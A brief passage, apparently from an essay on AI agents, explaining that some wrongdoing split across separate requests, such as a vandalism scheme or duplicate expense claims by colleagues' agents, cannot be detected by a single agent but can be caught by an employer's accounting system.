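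An agent can't detect some wrongdoing from a single request. In the art collector's scheme, for example, the two vandals needn't have known about each other. Similarly, Ana's agent can't tell that three of her colleagues' agents have claimed expenses for the same dinner, but her employer's accounting system can.
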